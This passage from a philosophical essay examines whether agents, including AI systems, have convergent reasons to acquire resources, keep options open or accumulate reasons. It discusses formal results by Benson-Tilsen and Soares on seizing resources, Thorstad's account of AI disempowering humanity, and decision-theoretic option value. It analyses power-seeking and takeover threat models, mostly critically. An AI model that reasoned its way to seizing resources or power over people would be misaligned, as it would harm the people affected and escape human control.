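An agent with a slightly different end can still have reason to acquire resources. If it wants the 30 units as soon as possible, it should spend about 7.3 hours on tools, which will let it finish in about 24.6 hours in total instead of 30. For a smaller task of only ten units as soon as possible, it should start work immediately.

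Uncertainty can also restore the reason to acquire resources. Suppose each unit has a one in ten chance of being faulty, and the agent can't tell which ones are. If it makes 40 units by hand, it has roughly a 99.85 per cent chance of getting at least 30 sound ones. If it spent 15 hours on tools, it could make 62 units, and its chance of falling short would be negligible. If the agent cares only about making success as likely as possible, it should get the tools, even though they raise its chance of success by only about 0.15 percentage points.

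Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps rechecking its count because it can never be certain that the count is right. But an agent with even a minor other use for its time could reasonably stop at 99.85 per cent certainty. A goal that can be finished therefore still gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, but that reason is often so weak that almost anything would outweigh it.

### A model in which resources are cheap

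Perhaps these examples exaggerate the drawbacks of acquiring resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express Omohundro's argument mathematically and concluded that, under very general assumptions, rational agents will tend to seize all available resources.

In one model, the universe is divided into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region. The actions available depend on the resources it allocates to that region, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total value. Extra resources can only add to the available actions, so they never harm the agent.

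Some ways of gathering resources pay for themselves. Making solar panels takes energy, for instance, but the panels later return more than they took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a *cheap lunch* if it produces new resources in a region and doesn't permanently use up any that it borrows. They then prove three results, of which the first two concern regions whose state doesn't matter to the agent:

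- If the agent could carry out a cheap lunch in the region with resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one of its best plans involves gathering resources there.
- If those new resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* best plan involves gathering resources there.
- The second result still holds for a region the agent does care about, if what it gains elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

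"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a toy universe made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care about some regions more than others. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it will burn all the bits in that region except perhaps one. If it does care about the region, it will turn some of the bits there into 1s and may burn the rest. Either way it changes the region, which would be bad for anyone who lived there and wanted the bits left as they were.

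The first result shows only that gathering resources is among the agent's best plans, so the agent could do equally well without gathering them. The second result shows that the agent has decisive reason to gather resources, but only when it can do so without permanently using up any others.

The agent with 40 hours doesn't meet this condition. If we count its hours as resources, it can't recover the hours it spends acquiring tools, so acquiring them isn't a "cheap lunch". In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent can act in every region at once and cares only about how things end up. Gathering resources in one region takes no time away from working in another, and delay matters only if it changes the final outcome. This may be a fair description of an agent that can copy itself and has no deadline, but it poorly describes one that can do only one thing at a time.

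When acquisition has a lasting cost, the theorems no longer settle whether an agent should acquire, and one has to compare the gain with the cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this. They write that one would have to argue that the resources where people live weren't worth the cost of taking in order to show that a superintelligent machine with no interest in people would leave them alone. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around a hundred million joules in living matter. Similarly, they expect such a machine to trade only while trading brings it more than taking would.

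Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't think people would be safe just because there is more energy in space than on Earth, since the agent could take energy from both. This is right if the agent can pursue both at once. But if something it needs for the work is scarce, the better source gives it a reason not to use the worse one. An agent with 40 hours and two toolsheds, one much better stocked, has no reason to spend an hour at the worse one until it has exhausted the better one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that they in effect assume a more or less omniscient agent, so their results may have little bearing on which plans a limited agent would find.

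### Other ends

Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he would probably fail, and the calculation about tools includes both considerations. But his time matters to him because he has other things to do with it, and he remarks that a cost is just something one doesn't want. The downside of acquiring resources therefore depends on what else the agent wants. Suppose the agent with 40 hours dislikes looking for tools so much that each hour of looking is as bad as losing three units. It then shouldn't look for any, even though the tools are as good as before and it has plenty of time to use them.

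Thorstad's other ends, such as fairness, are why he wouldn't rob a bank. The risk of failure doesn't explain it, since he stipulates that he would get away with it, and neither does lost time, since a robbery needn't take long.

Ends like these can either count against acquisition or rule it out. Suppose the agent could get its tools only by stealing them from a neighbour, and counts the theft as a loss of 25 units. With 40 hours, it would gain 22.5 units by using the tools, so it leaves them alone. With 1,000 hours, it would gain more than 24,000 units, so it steals them, even though it dislikes theft just as much. If the agent instead had an absolute rule against stealing, it would leave the tools alone however long it had. Thorstad seems to be somewhere in between. He admits to bending his scruples now and then, but says he would not toss them dramatically aside even for a great gain.

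He argues that an AI system would disempower humanity to gain power only if it were extremely misaligned. It might give far too little weight to the harm, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might value some goal so much that achievable progress on it would outweigh the harm, which he calls *rapid swamping*. He thinks nobody has given good grounds for expecting either.

The example of theft makes swamping look easier than Thorstad suggests, because a large enough project will outweigh any scruple of fixed weight, even if the scruple isn't unusually weak or the agent's desire unusually strong. However, a decent agent's scruples would not normally have a fixed weight. Supplying an enormous project would usually mean stealing from many people, and an agent that cares about its neighbours will mind that more than stealing from one. Swamping is then likely only if the benefits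 grow faster than the harm. That depends partly on the agent's values and partly on the world, and Thorstad's case for human restraint can't settle it for agents that may not share human values.

### An aversion to power as such

An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, regardless of what it could do with the power, and a strong enough aversion would outweigh any instrumental reason to acquire resources. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligence without rivals might have a final value that rules out developing certain technologies, or a binding commitment not to develop them.

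Some strong claims about convergence imply that an agent with randomly chosen ends would almost certainly choose the more powerful of two positions. Tarsney thinks no claim this strong can hold if agents may have arbitrarily strong aversions to particular kinds of action. But it might still be true that an agent with randomly chosen ends is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's ends has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it, so the two should balance out.

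For example, suppose acquiring tools is worth 22.5 units to each of three agents. One has no feelings about acquiring as such, one likes it as much as gaining 50 units, and one dislikes it as much as losing 50. The first two will acquire tools and the third won't. The opposing feelings cancel out across the group, so the usefulness of the tools explains why the majority acquires them.

Tarsney presents this only as a natural assumption and says it needs its own paper. The assumption certainly depends on the observer's ignorance. If designers deliberately tried, with some success, to make their agents averse to seeking power, then aversion would be more common than attraction and most agents might hold back. Attraction might be more common if training tended to reward agents for gathering resources. To know which is more common, one would have to find out how the agents got their goals.

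### Settling for enough

An agent with a modest end can still try to make success as likely as possible, as the agent that wanted 30 sound units did. One might therefore try to change how an agent chooses, as well as what it wants. For example, one might design it to *satisfice*, which means to accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea of designing agents this way to Herbert Simon, who suggested it in 1956.

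Satisficing removes the need to acquire resources only when the agent can meet its standard with what it already has. For example, a satisficer with 40 hours can make 40 units by hand, so it needn't acquire tools if it accepts any plan yielding at least 35 units. But if its standard is 50 units, it must spend at least 3.8 hours acquiring tools.

Satisficing also does little to rule out acquisition. The agent that accepts 35 units could spend 31 hours on tools and still meet its standard, although this would be worse than working by hand. Its standard doesn't determine which of the good-enough plans it picks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more worrying example, in which a satisficer might build a powerful agent and have it pursue the goal single-mindedly, because that is one very reliable way to meet a standard.

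A designer could add a rule that the agent should choose the good-enough plan that acquires the least. The agent with the lower standard would then work by hand, but mostly because of the rule, which is a mild form of the aversion to acquiring that Tarsney discusses.

### Permission without requirement

The philosopher Joshua Gert makes room for restraint in another way. He argues against a retreat to satisficing, according to Metapsychology's review of his 2004 book *Brute Rationality*. In *Requiring and justifying* (2003), he instead distinguishes two kinds of strength that a reason can have. Its *justifying* strength is its power to make an otherwise irrational action permissible, and its *requiring* strength is its power to make an action required that one could otherwise permissibly leave undone. A reason can have a great deal of justifying strength and very little requiring strength.

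The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons* applies a distinction of this kind to morality, with the example of someone who could save a child from a burning building but would be severely burned. On one version of the view, an action is permissible if the justifying weight of the reasons for it is not less than the requiring weight of the reasons for any alternative. Suppose avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 5, and saving the child has 100 of each. Both actions are then permissible, staying outside because 500 is more than 100 and going in because 100 is more than 5. If each reason had only one weight, both actions could be permissible only if the weights were tied or couldn't be compared precisely.

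The reason to acquire resources might work the same way. Suppose it has a justifying weight of 60 and a requiring weight of 10, and the reason to get on with the task has 40 of each. Acquiring is permissible because its justifying weight of 60 exceeds the task's requiring weight of 40. Getting on with the task is also permissible because its justifying weight of 40 exceeds the requiring weight of 10 for acquiring. A strong reason to acquire would then make acquiring reasonable without making restraint irrational. In *Brute Rationality*, another review of the book, Miller says Gert's essential point is that an action never becomes required simply because its justification is strong enough.

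These weights are invented, so we need grounds for thinking that the reason to acquire has so little requiring strength. Gert's account of irrational action may provide them. As Miller reports it, an action is irrational if it puts the agent at real risk of significant pain, disability, loss of pleasure, loss of freedom or early death, without a sufficient chance of a compensating benefit to someone. The benefit can be avoiding one of these harms or gaining pleasure, ability or freedom.

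In Gert's account, losing freedom or ability makes an action irrational unless something compensates for the loss. Gaining freedom or ability can compensate for a loss, but merely failing to gain them isn't on the list of harms. So an agent seems to need a good reason to throw away its tools, but usually doesn't need one to decline more. Gert's account would then support keeping the options one has much more firmly than accumulating new ones.

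Other philosophers doubt that reasons have two kinds of strength. Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues that one can't define a reason's weight by the overall verdicts it helps to produce, and that existing proposals for combining the two weights lead to wildly implausible verdicts about particular cases. Sergio Tenenbaum worries that the distinction would let people switch between options arbitrarily. For example, it would let someone accept serious burns to save one child today and refuse a slight burn to save another tomorrow, without being irrational on either day. Gert (2014), in *Perform a Justified Option*, defends the distinction against Douglas Portmore, who holds a maximising view of rationality. Gert argues that the distinction helps explain why people usually have so many rational options.

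The distinction is most plausible when an agent's reasons come from different sources, such as its own safety and the needs of strangers. It is much less plausible for the agent with 40 hours that wants only to make as many units as possible. All its reasons come from that one end, so nothing else it cares about could justify working by hand and making 40 units when it could have made 62.5. If a person made the same choice because they preferred to spend the time with their family, it would be easy to see why they weren't being irrational.

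Where an agent may rationally refrain from acquiring resources, it may also rationally acquire them. Predicting which it will do requires knowing something about its habits or preferences.

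## When more options are worth having

An agent with no reason to gather more tools may still have reason to keep the options it already has. Of the means that help with almost any end, keeping an option open seems to demand the least, because the agent never has to use the option. The strength of this reason depends mostly on what the agent will learn before it chooses.

### A menu and its best item

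Call the set of things an agent can choose from its *menu*. Suppose the agent will choose the best item and cares only about which item it ends up with. The menu M is then worth exactly as much as its best item:

V(M) = max u(x), for all x in M,

where u(x) is the value of item x to the agent. Adding an item can raise this maximum or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. So a free option is never bad. Tarsney uses the same rule when he values an agent's position by the best plan available from there.

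The rule also implies that most extra options are worth nothing. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) point out in *Temptation and Self-Control* that a standard decision-maker who prefers one menu to another gains nothing from combining them, because the better menu already contains the best item. By this reasoning, a menu of ten thousand items is worth no more than its best item alone, and an agent that knows which item is best could discard the rest. The case for keeping options open therefore has to come from something the agent doesn't yet know.

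### Learning before choosing

Suppose option A has a utility of 10 and option B has a utility of either 0 or 20, with equal probability, so each has an expected utility of 10. If the agent will learn nothing more before it chooses, having both options is worth 10, the same as having either one. If it will learn B's utility before it chooses, it will take B if that utility is 20 and A if it is 0. Having both options is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15.

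The *option value* of leaving a choice open is how much choosing later, rather than now, is worth to the agent. Here the option value is 5 if the agent will learn B's payoff before choosing and zero if it won't. The agent shouldn't give up more than that to keep both options available, so if waiting means giving up 6, it should take A or B immediately.

Imperfect information is worth less. Suppose a test predicts B's payoff correctly 80 per cent of the time. B is then worth 16 after a good result and 4 after a bad one, so having both options is worth 13 and the option value falls to 3. If A's payoff were 17, the test would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A whatever the result.

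The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the results it might have observed, so it gets the highest of the acts' average payoffs. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it gets the average of the highest payoffs. In symbols, where the e's are the possible results and the A's are the acts:

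max over j of Σₖ Pr(eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) ≤ Σₖ Pr(eₖ) × (max over j of EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)).

In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 15. Skyrms adds that the informed decision is strictly better if there is any chance that the information will affect what the agent does. Others had the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

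The theorem needs several conditions, including that the agent loses nothing by looking and that looking leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later. He checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

The agent must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms also imagines a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst act. Neither should expect to gain from looking. However, Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if the agent expects its probabilities to shift without becoming certain of anything, provided it regards the shift as a genuine learning experience.

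The theorem can also fail when someone has predicted the agent's choice. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, here taking only the opaque box. If the agent looked inside the opaque box before choosing, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. That would be evidence that the opaque box was empty, so the agent would refuse an offer to look.

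Gallow describes an agent that would even give up resources to avoid learning something. The agent wants only paperclips, and it will soon have the chance to hand over one. It has already received 100 if a predictor, having analysed its program, foresaw that it would hand over the one. It will learn the prediction unless it gives up 90 paperclips now. Once it knew the prediction, it would see no point in handing one over. It expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so it expects to end up with none. If it gives up the 90 to stay ignorant, it will hand over the one and expects to end up with 9. If it could bind itself to hand over the one regardless, it would refuse to give up the 90 and expect to end up with 99. Learning the prediction is bad for this agent only because it can't trust itself to stick to the better plan afterwards.

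Causal decision theory, the main rival to evidential decision theory, evaluates acts by what they would bring about, and it also runs into trouble. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a psychologist who has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks someone would take without further evidence. That person can therefore expect a dollar by choosing blind. If they first read a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability, they would follow it and expect only 90 cents.

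These cases are unusual because someone has made the payoffs depend on the agent's dispositions. They would be more common for an agent whose program others can inspect. In most ordinary choices the theorem's conditions hold well enough, and the main question is whether the agent will receive any new information.

### Not knowing what one will want

An agent can know everything about its options and still not know which it will prefer. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which a person will later pick one item. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, but allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either.

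Suppose a diner must choose a restaurant this morning and is equally likely to want fish or steak this evening. The dish they want will be worth 10 to them, and the other will be worth 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average, while a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. The best-item rule can't describe this preference, because it makes the combined menu only as good as the better single-dish menu.

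Kreps needs one more condition. If adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that includes the first one mustn't improve that either. He proved that a person whose preferences between menus are consistent and meet these conditions chooses as if they were unsure of their future tastes. They value a menu as

V(M) = Σₛ (max over x in M of u(x, s)),

where each s is a possible future taste and u(x, s) is the value of item x given that taste, weighted for how much that taste counts. This is again a sum of maxima, as in Good's theorem, although here the person is waiting to learn about themselves.

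The theorem describes a pattern of choices, which someone could follow out of habit without thinking about future tastes. In Kreps's model, different sets of possible tastes can also explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removes most of this ambiguity by studying a richer set of choices. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu.

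People have good reason to prepare for changes in their tastes. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, cites evidence that people underestimate how much they will change. He also borrows a comparison to money from Ian Carter, who observes that we value it partly as a means to satisfying "whatever our future desires turn out to be". Schmidt concludes that choice has *non-specific* value, meaning it is useful regardless of which particular options it includes.

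But this reason for keeping options open depends on caring now about satisfying one's later tastes, as the diner does. An agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to keep an oven in case it comes to want cakes. It might keep the oven in case ovens help make paperclips, but then it would be uncertain about facts, not about its future tastes. Bostrom expects capable agents to protect their ends from change, and the better they succeed, the less Kreps's argument applies to them.

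### Choices that cannot be undone

Another argument for flexibility comes from the economics of conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Waiting lets the decision-maker learn more before making a choice that can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that this adds to the value of waiting, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk.

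In a small example, developing a valley earns 6 in each of two periods and is irreversible. Leaving it wild is worth 5 in the first period and either 0 or 10 with equal probability in the second.

- Developing immediately is worth 12.
- Waiting without learning anything is worth 11. The valley yields 5 now, and the agent then develops it for 6, because leaving it wild is worth only 5 on average.
- Waiting and learning the second-period value is worth 13. The agent develops the valley if the value turns out to be 0 and leaves it wild if it is 10, which averages 8 on top of the first 5.

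The prospect of learning adds 2 to the value of waiting and changes the best decision. Economists call this added value *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. If the agent could restore the valley at no cost, for instance, it should develop now and reconsider later. That plan would be worth 14.

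Waiting to learn more also helps only if the agent can learn without going ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls Arrow and Fisher's case one of "independent learning", because the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the agent had to build a hotel in the valley to find out whether tourists would visit, it would learn nothing about them by waiting.

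Even when all these conditions hold, the agent may have decisive reason to commit. If leaving the valley wild were worth only 3 in the first period, waiting and learning would be worth 11. The prospect of learning would still add 2 to the value of waiting, but developing immediately would be worth 12, so the agent should do that.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this option value from the value of information to the whole decision. In the original example, learning makes waiting better by 2 but improves the agent's prospects by only 1, because an agent that expected to learn nothing would develop immediately and get 12 rather than wait and get 11. So the agent should pay at most 1 for the information. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the agent can develop only part of the land.

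### When more options make an agent worse off

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejects an argument people often give for having more options, which is that nobody has to take the extra ones. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarises the argument as the thought that someone who doesn't want a new option can't be worse off for having it, and someone who does want it will be better off. At least four kinds of case seem to support Dworkin.

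*Deliberation.* Gallow notes that comparing the items on a larger menu takes more effort, so it isn't irrational to prefer a curated list. If comparing A with B takes effort worth 6, an agent shouldn't do it for an option worth 5, but this shows only that the option wasn't free. The psychologist Barry Schwartz makes the stronger claim that people in rich countries have so much choice that it debilitates them. Schmidt argues that neither experiments nor wider social trends support this. But he is defending more choice for whole societies, and he accepts that competing values can sometimes justify having less.

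*Temptation.* Gul and Pesendorfer describe someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger by midday. They give each item x two values, u(x) for how good it is when there is no temptation, and v(x) for how tempting it is. A menu is worth

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the items on the menu, and x is what the person will choose. The cost of self-control is the difference in temptation between the most tempting item and the one chosen.

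Lecture notes from Columbia University rate foods by how good they are for the person (u) and how tempting they are (v). Salad has a u of 4 and a v of 0, fish has 2 and 1, and a burger has 1 and 4. A menu with only salad is worth 4. If fish is added, the person still chooses salad, but having to resist the fish lowers the menu's value by 1, to 3. If the burger is added instead, the person chooses it, because its u and v add up to 5 and the salad's add up to 4. That menu is worth only 1, the burger's u.

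The fish case is like deliberation, since the extra option makes the person worse off even though they turn it down. The burger case is a stronger objection to the basic argument. A menu is worth only as much as the item the agent will choose from it, but the argument assumes it is worth as much as its best item. If the agent will later choose badly by its present standards, a longer menu can be worse. The same could happen to an agent that expects its ends to change and doesn't want its future self to act on the new ones.

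The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the ability to make concessions. Suppose a house is worth 200 to a buyer, and the seller would accept anything above 150. If they would otherwise settle at 175, the buyer gains 25. If the buyer can first make it impossible to pay more than 155, and the seller knows this, the seller does best to accept 155, and the buyer gains 45.

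Losing the option to pay more helps the buyer only because the seller knows about it. If the buyer gave up the option in secret, the seller would still hold out for 175 and the sale would fall through. The buyer would do just as well keeping the option if the seller believed it was gone. The option hurt the buyer because it led the seller to demand a higher price. To get rid of it, the buyer needs another option, the ability to bind itself. The person who avoids burgers by choosing a vegetarian restaurant relies on a similar ability.

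*Resentment and pressure.* Gallow mentions that having more choices than other people can provoke resentment and competition. Pomona College's course notes describe a subtler example from Dworkin. Tests can now show whether a fetus has a condition such as Down's syndrome, and parents may legally be able to end the pregnancy, so having a child with such a condition has become more of a choice. Parents who would have had the child anyway may now have to justify themselves to people who think they chose wrongly.

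These parents can't escape the pressure by ignoring the new option, since declining the test is a choice too. Replying that nobody has to take the extra option therefore doesn't address the problem. The parents have also lost an option they had before, which was to have the child without anyone regarding this as their decision. The case shows that an option can leave people worse off even if nobody uses it. This is compatible with the claim that an extra option is never bad if adding it changes nothing else.

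One could protect that claim from every counterexample by counting anything bad about an option as a cost, but Gallow warns that this makes the claim uninteresting. Cost-free abilities would then be never bad to have by definition, and so would cost-free birthday candles. To learn anything about what an agent should do, one has to know whether its options are in fact free and whether it will choose well among them.

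### Options, resources and survival

Keeping options open often goes together with holding resources and staying alive, because an agent has no options once it is dead and few without money. But an agent can also gain resources by giving up options. The OECD notes that some capital equipment has only one use and is hard to convert to any other, citing investment in fishing fleets as the usual example. A company that borrows money to buy trawlers has more equipment than before but less choice about what business to be in. Someone who turns down a lucrative ten-year contract keeps more options but has less money.

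Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that an act that leaves more options open can be worse for survival. In each round, the agent can exit safely, which ends the game, or play, with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again, so playing can lead to many more choices than exiting, which leads to none. Yet an agent that only wants to stay alive should exit immediately, because any plan that begins with playing gives it at most a five in six chance of survival.

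So the number of options an agent has can be a poor guide to how well placed it is. The number also depends on how one counts. Schmidt compares César, who can choose between two bottles of wine, with Tatiana, who can choose between two large wine cellars. Each has two options in a sense, but Tatiana plainly has more choice. Schmidt prefers a measure on which every extra option adds some freedom, but an option adds more if it is valuable or opens up further options. On this measure, being able to afford a car adds much more freedom than a fiftieth brand of bottled water does.

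### How much another option is worth

Suppose the agent has A, which pays 10, and can keep open any number of independent gambles like B, each with an even chance of paying 0 or 20. It will learn what each gamble pays before it chooses one option. With n gambles, its menu is worth 20 − 10/2ⁿ.

| Gambles kept open | Value of the menu | Value added by the last gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
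| 2 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 19.99 | 0.01 |

Every additional gamble is worth something, so the agent always has some reason to keep another open for free. But if each one costs 2, it should keep only two. Even an unlimited supply of free gambles would add at most 10 to the value of having A alone, since no item pays more than 20. An agent with a more open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might keep finding options that could improve on its best one so far. It should still give up no more for each option than the improvement it expects from having it.

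All the value in this example comes from what the gambles might pay. Some philosophers think that choice also has value of its own. Schmidt mentions Thomas Hurka's view that agency requires being able to reject options. If that is right and agency is valuable for its own sake, then so is choice. Gustafsson (2020) disputes this kind of view in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, which sets out five conditions he thinks freedom of choice would have to meet to be intrinsically valuable. One is that a menu offers some intrinsically valuable freedom whenever rational people could disagree about which item is best.

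Whoever is right about people, an agent could value choice for its own sake, and it would then have reason to keep options it knew it would never use. But that reason depends on an end that many agents may lack. An agent that wants only paperclips would have no reason to give up even one to keep an option that could never lead to more.

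## Second-order reasons to accumulate reasons, and to set them aside

An agent may also have a reason, independent of what it wants, to gain means. More means make more actions possible, and an agent that can do more will usually have more reasons to act. If it is good to have more reasons, then every agent has reason to keep accumulating means, no matter how many it already has.

Such a reason would be a *second-order reason*, or a reason about reasons. The term can cover three different things:

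- *A reason to act, or not to act, for certain reasons.* Whiting, in *Against Second-Order Reasons*, imagines that Kelly has promised Dave to choose their daughter's school on educational grounds and not for the sake of their careers. The promise doesn't favour any particular school. It favours choosing for some reasons rather than others.
- *A reason to come to have more reasons.* Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat gains a reason to go next door. If gaining that reason counted in favour of making the promise, it would be a second-order reason of this kind.
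- *A reason to become able to act on reasons one has or may later have.* Someone who can't swim has a reason to learn, in case a child falls into a lake.

On some views, people have no reason to do what they can't do, so learning to swim would itself give someone a reason to dive in and save a drowning child. Even then, the point of learning is to save the child, and the extra reason is only a by-product.

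Whiting uses "second-order" only for reasons like Kelly's. If Dave offers her £10 to write down five reasons for going to the cinema, his offer concerns reasons, but it is an ordinary reason to act. A reason to gain more reasons would also be an ordinary reason to act, such as by making a promise or buying a tool. So even if Whiting is right that there are no second-order reasons, agents might have reason to accumulate reasons.

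### The accumulation argument

Nobody seems to have defended this argument in print in quite this form, so it has to be reconstructed:

1. Gaining a new means makes new actions possible.
2. The agent will have reasons to do some of those actions, so gaining a means brings it new reasons.
3. An agent has reason to put itself in a position where it has more reasons.
4. So an agent always has reason to gain another means, however many it already has.

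The most similar published claims are weaker. Sharadin mentions Christine Korsgaard's view that all rational agents have an instrumental reason to value their own capacity for having goals, whatever those goals are. But people can value this capacity without wanting as many goals as possible, just as they can value being able to speak without wanting to talk all day.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because a reason to acquire more can persist indefinitely and still be outweighed every time. An agent might have some reason to get an eleventh tool, and then a twelfth, but each time have more reason to get on with its work. Thorstad notes that he, like most people, hopes to be paid every month, but that very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity.

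The main problem is with premise 3. Someone who buys a car gains reasons to insure it, service it and find somewhere to park it, and someone who gets a headache gains a reason to take an aspirin. But nobody would count these reasons as advantages of the car or the headache.

### The case of promises

Promising is a cleaner test because it creates reasons so easily. Suppose Ana could promise each of a hundred friends that she will wave to them tomorrow. Each promise would give her another reason to wave, and she could keep them all. Some of her friends might enjoy it, which would be a reason to promise. But she has no reason to make the promises merely to have a hundred more reasons and act on them.

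*Against conditional beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the philosopher Johann Frick's suggestion that the reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it. The essay points out that "if I make a promise, I keep it" is logically equivalent to "I don't make a promise and fail to keep it". Ana can satisfy this by keeping her promises or by making none. If she has an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping each of a hundred promises, her chance of keeping them all is only about 37 per cent. If she makes none, she is certain not to break any. So if she cares only about not breaking promises, each new one adds risk without any benefit.

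Frick's main interest is procreation. In *Making people happy, not making happy people*, Frick (2014) defends the intuition that we have strong reason not to create someone whose life would be worse than never existing, but that the prospect of a good life gives us no reason to create anyone. He thinks promising has a similar structure. Aaron (2022) argues that this analogy and others like it fail. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account but find it more plausible than earlier ones. Even if the analogy with procreation fails, promises can still be a counterexample to premise 3.

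In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) attributes the difficulty about creating people to the assumption that well-being is something to be "promoted". Premise 3 relies on a similar assumption, that reasons are goods to stockpile. But the usual point of responding to a reason is to deal with whatever gave rise to it.

A defender of the accumulation argument might reply that promises are a special case because they tie people down, and that perhaps premise 3 holds only for reasons that come with new abilities. Suppose a first-aid course gives someone a 2 per cent chance of saving a life, which they value at 1,000. The expected benefit is 20, and the effort counts for only 5 against it, so they should take the course. They could then give themselves more reasons to use their training by causing accidents, but they have no reason to do that. The training is valuable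 because people may get hurt anyway, and its value depends on how many people will need help. So the restricted premise is plausible only if it means that agents have reason to become able to act on reasons that will arise in any case.

### Counting the same reason twice

Suppose a sailor packs a rope because someone might fall overboard. If someone does, the sailor will have a reason to throw it. Does this future reason add anything to the case for packing the rope?

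A debate about value suggests that having a reason to do something doesn't itself give us another reason to do it. According to T. M. Scanlon's *buck-passing account*, for something to be good is roughly for it to have other properties that give us reasons to favour it. Stratton-Lake (2017), in *The buck passing account of value*, observes that, on this account, the fact that there is a reason to care about something seems an odd further reason to care about it. It would be like treating the fact that there is an argument for a claim as another argument for it.

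Derek Parfit thought we could call such a fact a reason, as long as we gave it no force of its own. If a medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best, it would be odd to count three reasons to take it, since being the best consists in things like being safe and effective. Stratton-Lake replies that different facts give different reasons, so Parfit should accept the extra reason and say only that it adds no weight. But Parfit would then have to give up the natural principle that two reasons for an act are together stronger than either alone, and Stratton-Lake doesn't think he can coherently do that. Whichever of them is right, the medicine's being best doesn't strengthen the case for taking it.

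Wolf (2015), in *Where the Reasons Come From*, disagrees with Scanlon about which facts are more fundamental. Wolf thinks something's goodness explains why its other properties give us reasons, but he also rejects counting the goodness and those properties as separate reasons. If a golfer's ball lands next to the hole, its position and the goodness of the shot aren't two independent reasons to be pleased. Similarly, the sailor can justify packing the rope by the life it might save or by the reason there would be to throw it, but shouldn't add the two together.

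Having more reasons is a poor goal for an agent, because the number of reasons depends so much on how one describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of two reasons not to shoot someone, that it would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain. These overlap, so their combined weight isn't the sum of the two. Or suppose an agent wants to make units of something and doesn't care about their colour. A machine that can make them in ten colours gives the agent a reason to make red ones, a reason to make blue ones and so on, but it is no more useful than a machine that makes only grey ones.

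Premise 3 also leads to a regress. If an agent has reason to gain more reasons, that is itself one of its reasons. By premise 3, it has reason to be in a position where it has that reason too, and so on without end. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, objects to a similar hierarchy of reasons for desires. If every reason to desire something were also a reason to want to have the desire, there would be a reason to want to want it, and infinitely many more reasons that nobody could use.

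An infinite series of reasons is logically consistent, but it raises a problem for anyone who thinks each reason has weight. If every level weighed as much as the level below, acquiring even a teaspoon would be worth any sacrifice. If every level weighed half as much as the level below, the total would be exactly twice the weight of the original reason, and it is hard to see what would justify that figure or any other. If the higher levels weigh nothing, the regress is harmless, but then the additional reasons don't strengthen an agent's reason to acquire anything.

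### Taking up ends in order to have reasons
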